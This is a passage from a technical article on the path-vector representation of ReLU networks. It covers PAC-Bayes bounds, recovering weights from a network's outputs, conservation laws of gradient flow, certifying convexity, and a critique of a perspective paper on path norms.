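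Halving the KL term is not enough for the largest networks. With a divergence of 3 per weight and 55,000 training images, the KL term of the original bound is at least 0.8 for 25,000 weights and 6.4 for 1.5 million, and half of 6.4 still leaves the bound vacuous. The divergence of the path vectors can only be smaller, so calculating or estimating it might tighten the bounds further, but by how much is unknown.

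The argument does not carry over to the Wasserstein distance, which some PAC-Bayes bounds use, because switching to path vectors can increase it. This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single hidden unit, the weights (3, 3) and (0, 0) are 6 apart, but their path products differ by 9 and their two signs by 1 each, so the distance becomes 11.

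### Recovering the weights from the function

A network's function never determines its weights uniquely, because rescaling changes the weights but not the function. It may still determine them up to rescaling and the order of the hidden units. Suppose we know the path vector of the small network, (2, 4, −3, 1), and the signs of its weights. Since the products through A are 2 and 4, A's incoming weights are in the ratio 1 : 2, and choosing one of them fixes the other and the outgoing weight. A similar result holds locally for ReLU networks in general. Verbockhaven gives a new proof of the count behind G-SGD, in which the number of independent directions among the path products is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. It follows that the only small changes in the weights that leave the path vector unchanged are rescalings.

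The last step is to recover the path vector from the outputs. When only A is on, the small network computes 2x₁ + 4x₂, so the products through A are 2 and 4. When both units are on, it computes −x₁ + 5x₂, and subtracting gives −3 and 1 for B. Two suitable inputs from each region are enough if we know which region they belong to. This method fails for a hidden unit that never switches on or for two units that cancel each other, so identifiability theorems have to exclude such cases.

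### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For each hidden unit, it keeps the sum of the squared incoming weights (and bias) minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights constant. Since rescaling a unit does not change the loss, the sum of weight times derivative over the incoming weights must equal the same sum over the outgoing weights. The two sums of squares therefore change at the same rate. In the earlier training example, the sums of weight times derivative for A are 1 · 2 + 2 · 2 = 6 and 2 · 3 = 6. The conserved difference for A is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, and one ordinary gradient step with η = 0.01 changes it to 0.9999.

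After we scale A by 10, the conserved number is 499.96, and it stays at that value during training. It depends on how the unit is scaled, which the path vector leaves out. Initial scaling therefore has a lasting effect on training, so *Path-conditioned training* corrects the scaling at the start. Weight decay, however, shrinks the conserved numbers towards zero and so balances the units over time.

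*Conservation laws for neural network training* (Gribonval, 2024) presents work that extends the search for such laws to training with momentum and to other ways of measuring a step. A related question is whether the path vector, or another summary of the weights, follows its own rule during training, so that we could predict it without tracking the weights. For networks without activations, the product of the weight matrices follows such a rule if the initial weights are balanced. *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte et al., 2026) extends this result to a wider class of initial weights and shows that, in certain configurations, it holds only for that class.

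### Certifying that a network is convex

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Some image-processing methods need a network that is guaranteed to be convex, usually by forbidding negative weights after the first layer. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) use path products and activations to work out exactly when a ReLU network is convex.

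With one hidden layer, forbidding negative weights loses nothing. The small network, for instance, is not convex because B has an outgoing weight of −1, so its crease bends the wrong way. With two hidden layers, Gagneux and colleagues found a convex network that breaks the rule:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(−u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0) + max(2u₁ + u₂ − 0.5, 0), where u₁ = max(x₁, 0) and u₂ = max(x₂, 0).

The weight of −1 on u₁ does not break convexity, because whenever the unit that uses it is on, u₂ is greater than 1, so the other unit is also on and adds 2u₁. The products of the active paths through u₁ then sum to 1, which is positive. No network with the same layer sizes and only non-negative weights after the first layer can compute this function. Checking convexity this way requires the signs of the path products and the combinations of paths that can be on together, and the path norm contains neither. Gagneux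 and colleagues also built an exact algorithm for checking convexity, which is practical for small networks.

### The representation or the norm

*What Survives of Path Norms?*, a short 2026 perspective paper, acknowledges that bounds based on the path norm are often several orders of magnitude too large to be useful on their own. It argues that the lasting contribution of the 2015 work is the representation of a network by its path vector and path activations, which lets researchers study weights without the effect of rescaling. Its examples include identifiability, training methods, conservation laws, pruning and PAC-Bayes bounds.

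The theoretical examples support this better than the experimental ones. The output identity is exact, and the convexity results would be hard to state without it. In pruning, the path-based method was slightly less accurate on ordinary networks. Rouchouse and colleagues improved PAC-Bayes bounds by rescaling weights, and used the path vector only to prove that a still better bound exists. The speed-up from PathCond faded at higher learning rates.

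The contrast between the representation and the norm is also less sharp than the paper suggests. The path vector of a ResNet-18 is too large to store, so practical methods have to extract a few numbers from it, and those that take the least computation come from norms. The path-metric for pruning is a difference between two path norms, and the path-magnitude of a weight comes from the derivative of one.
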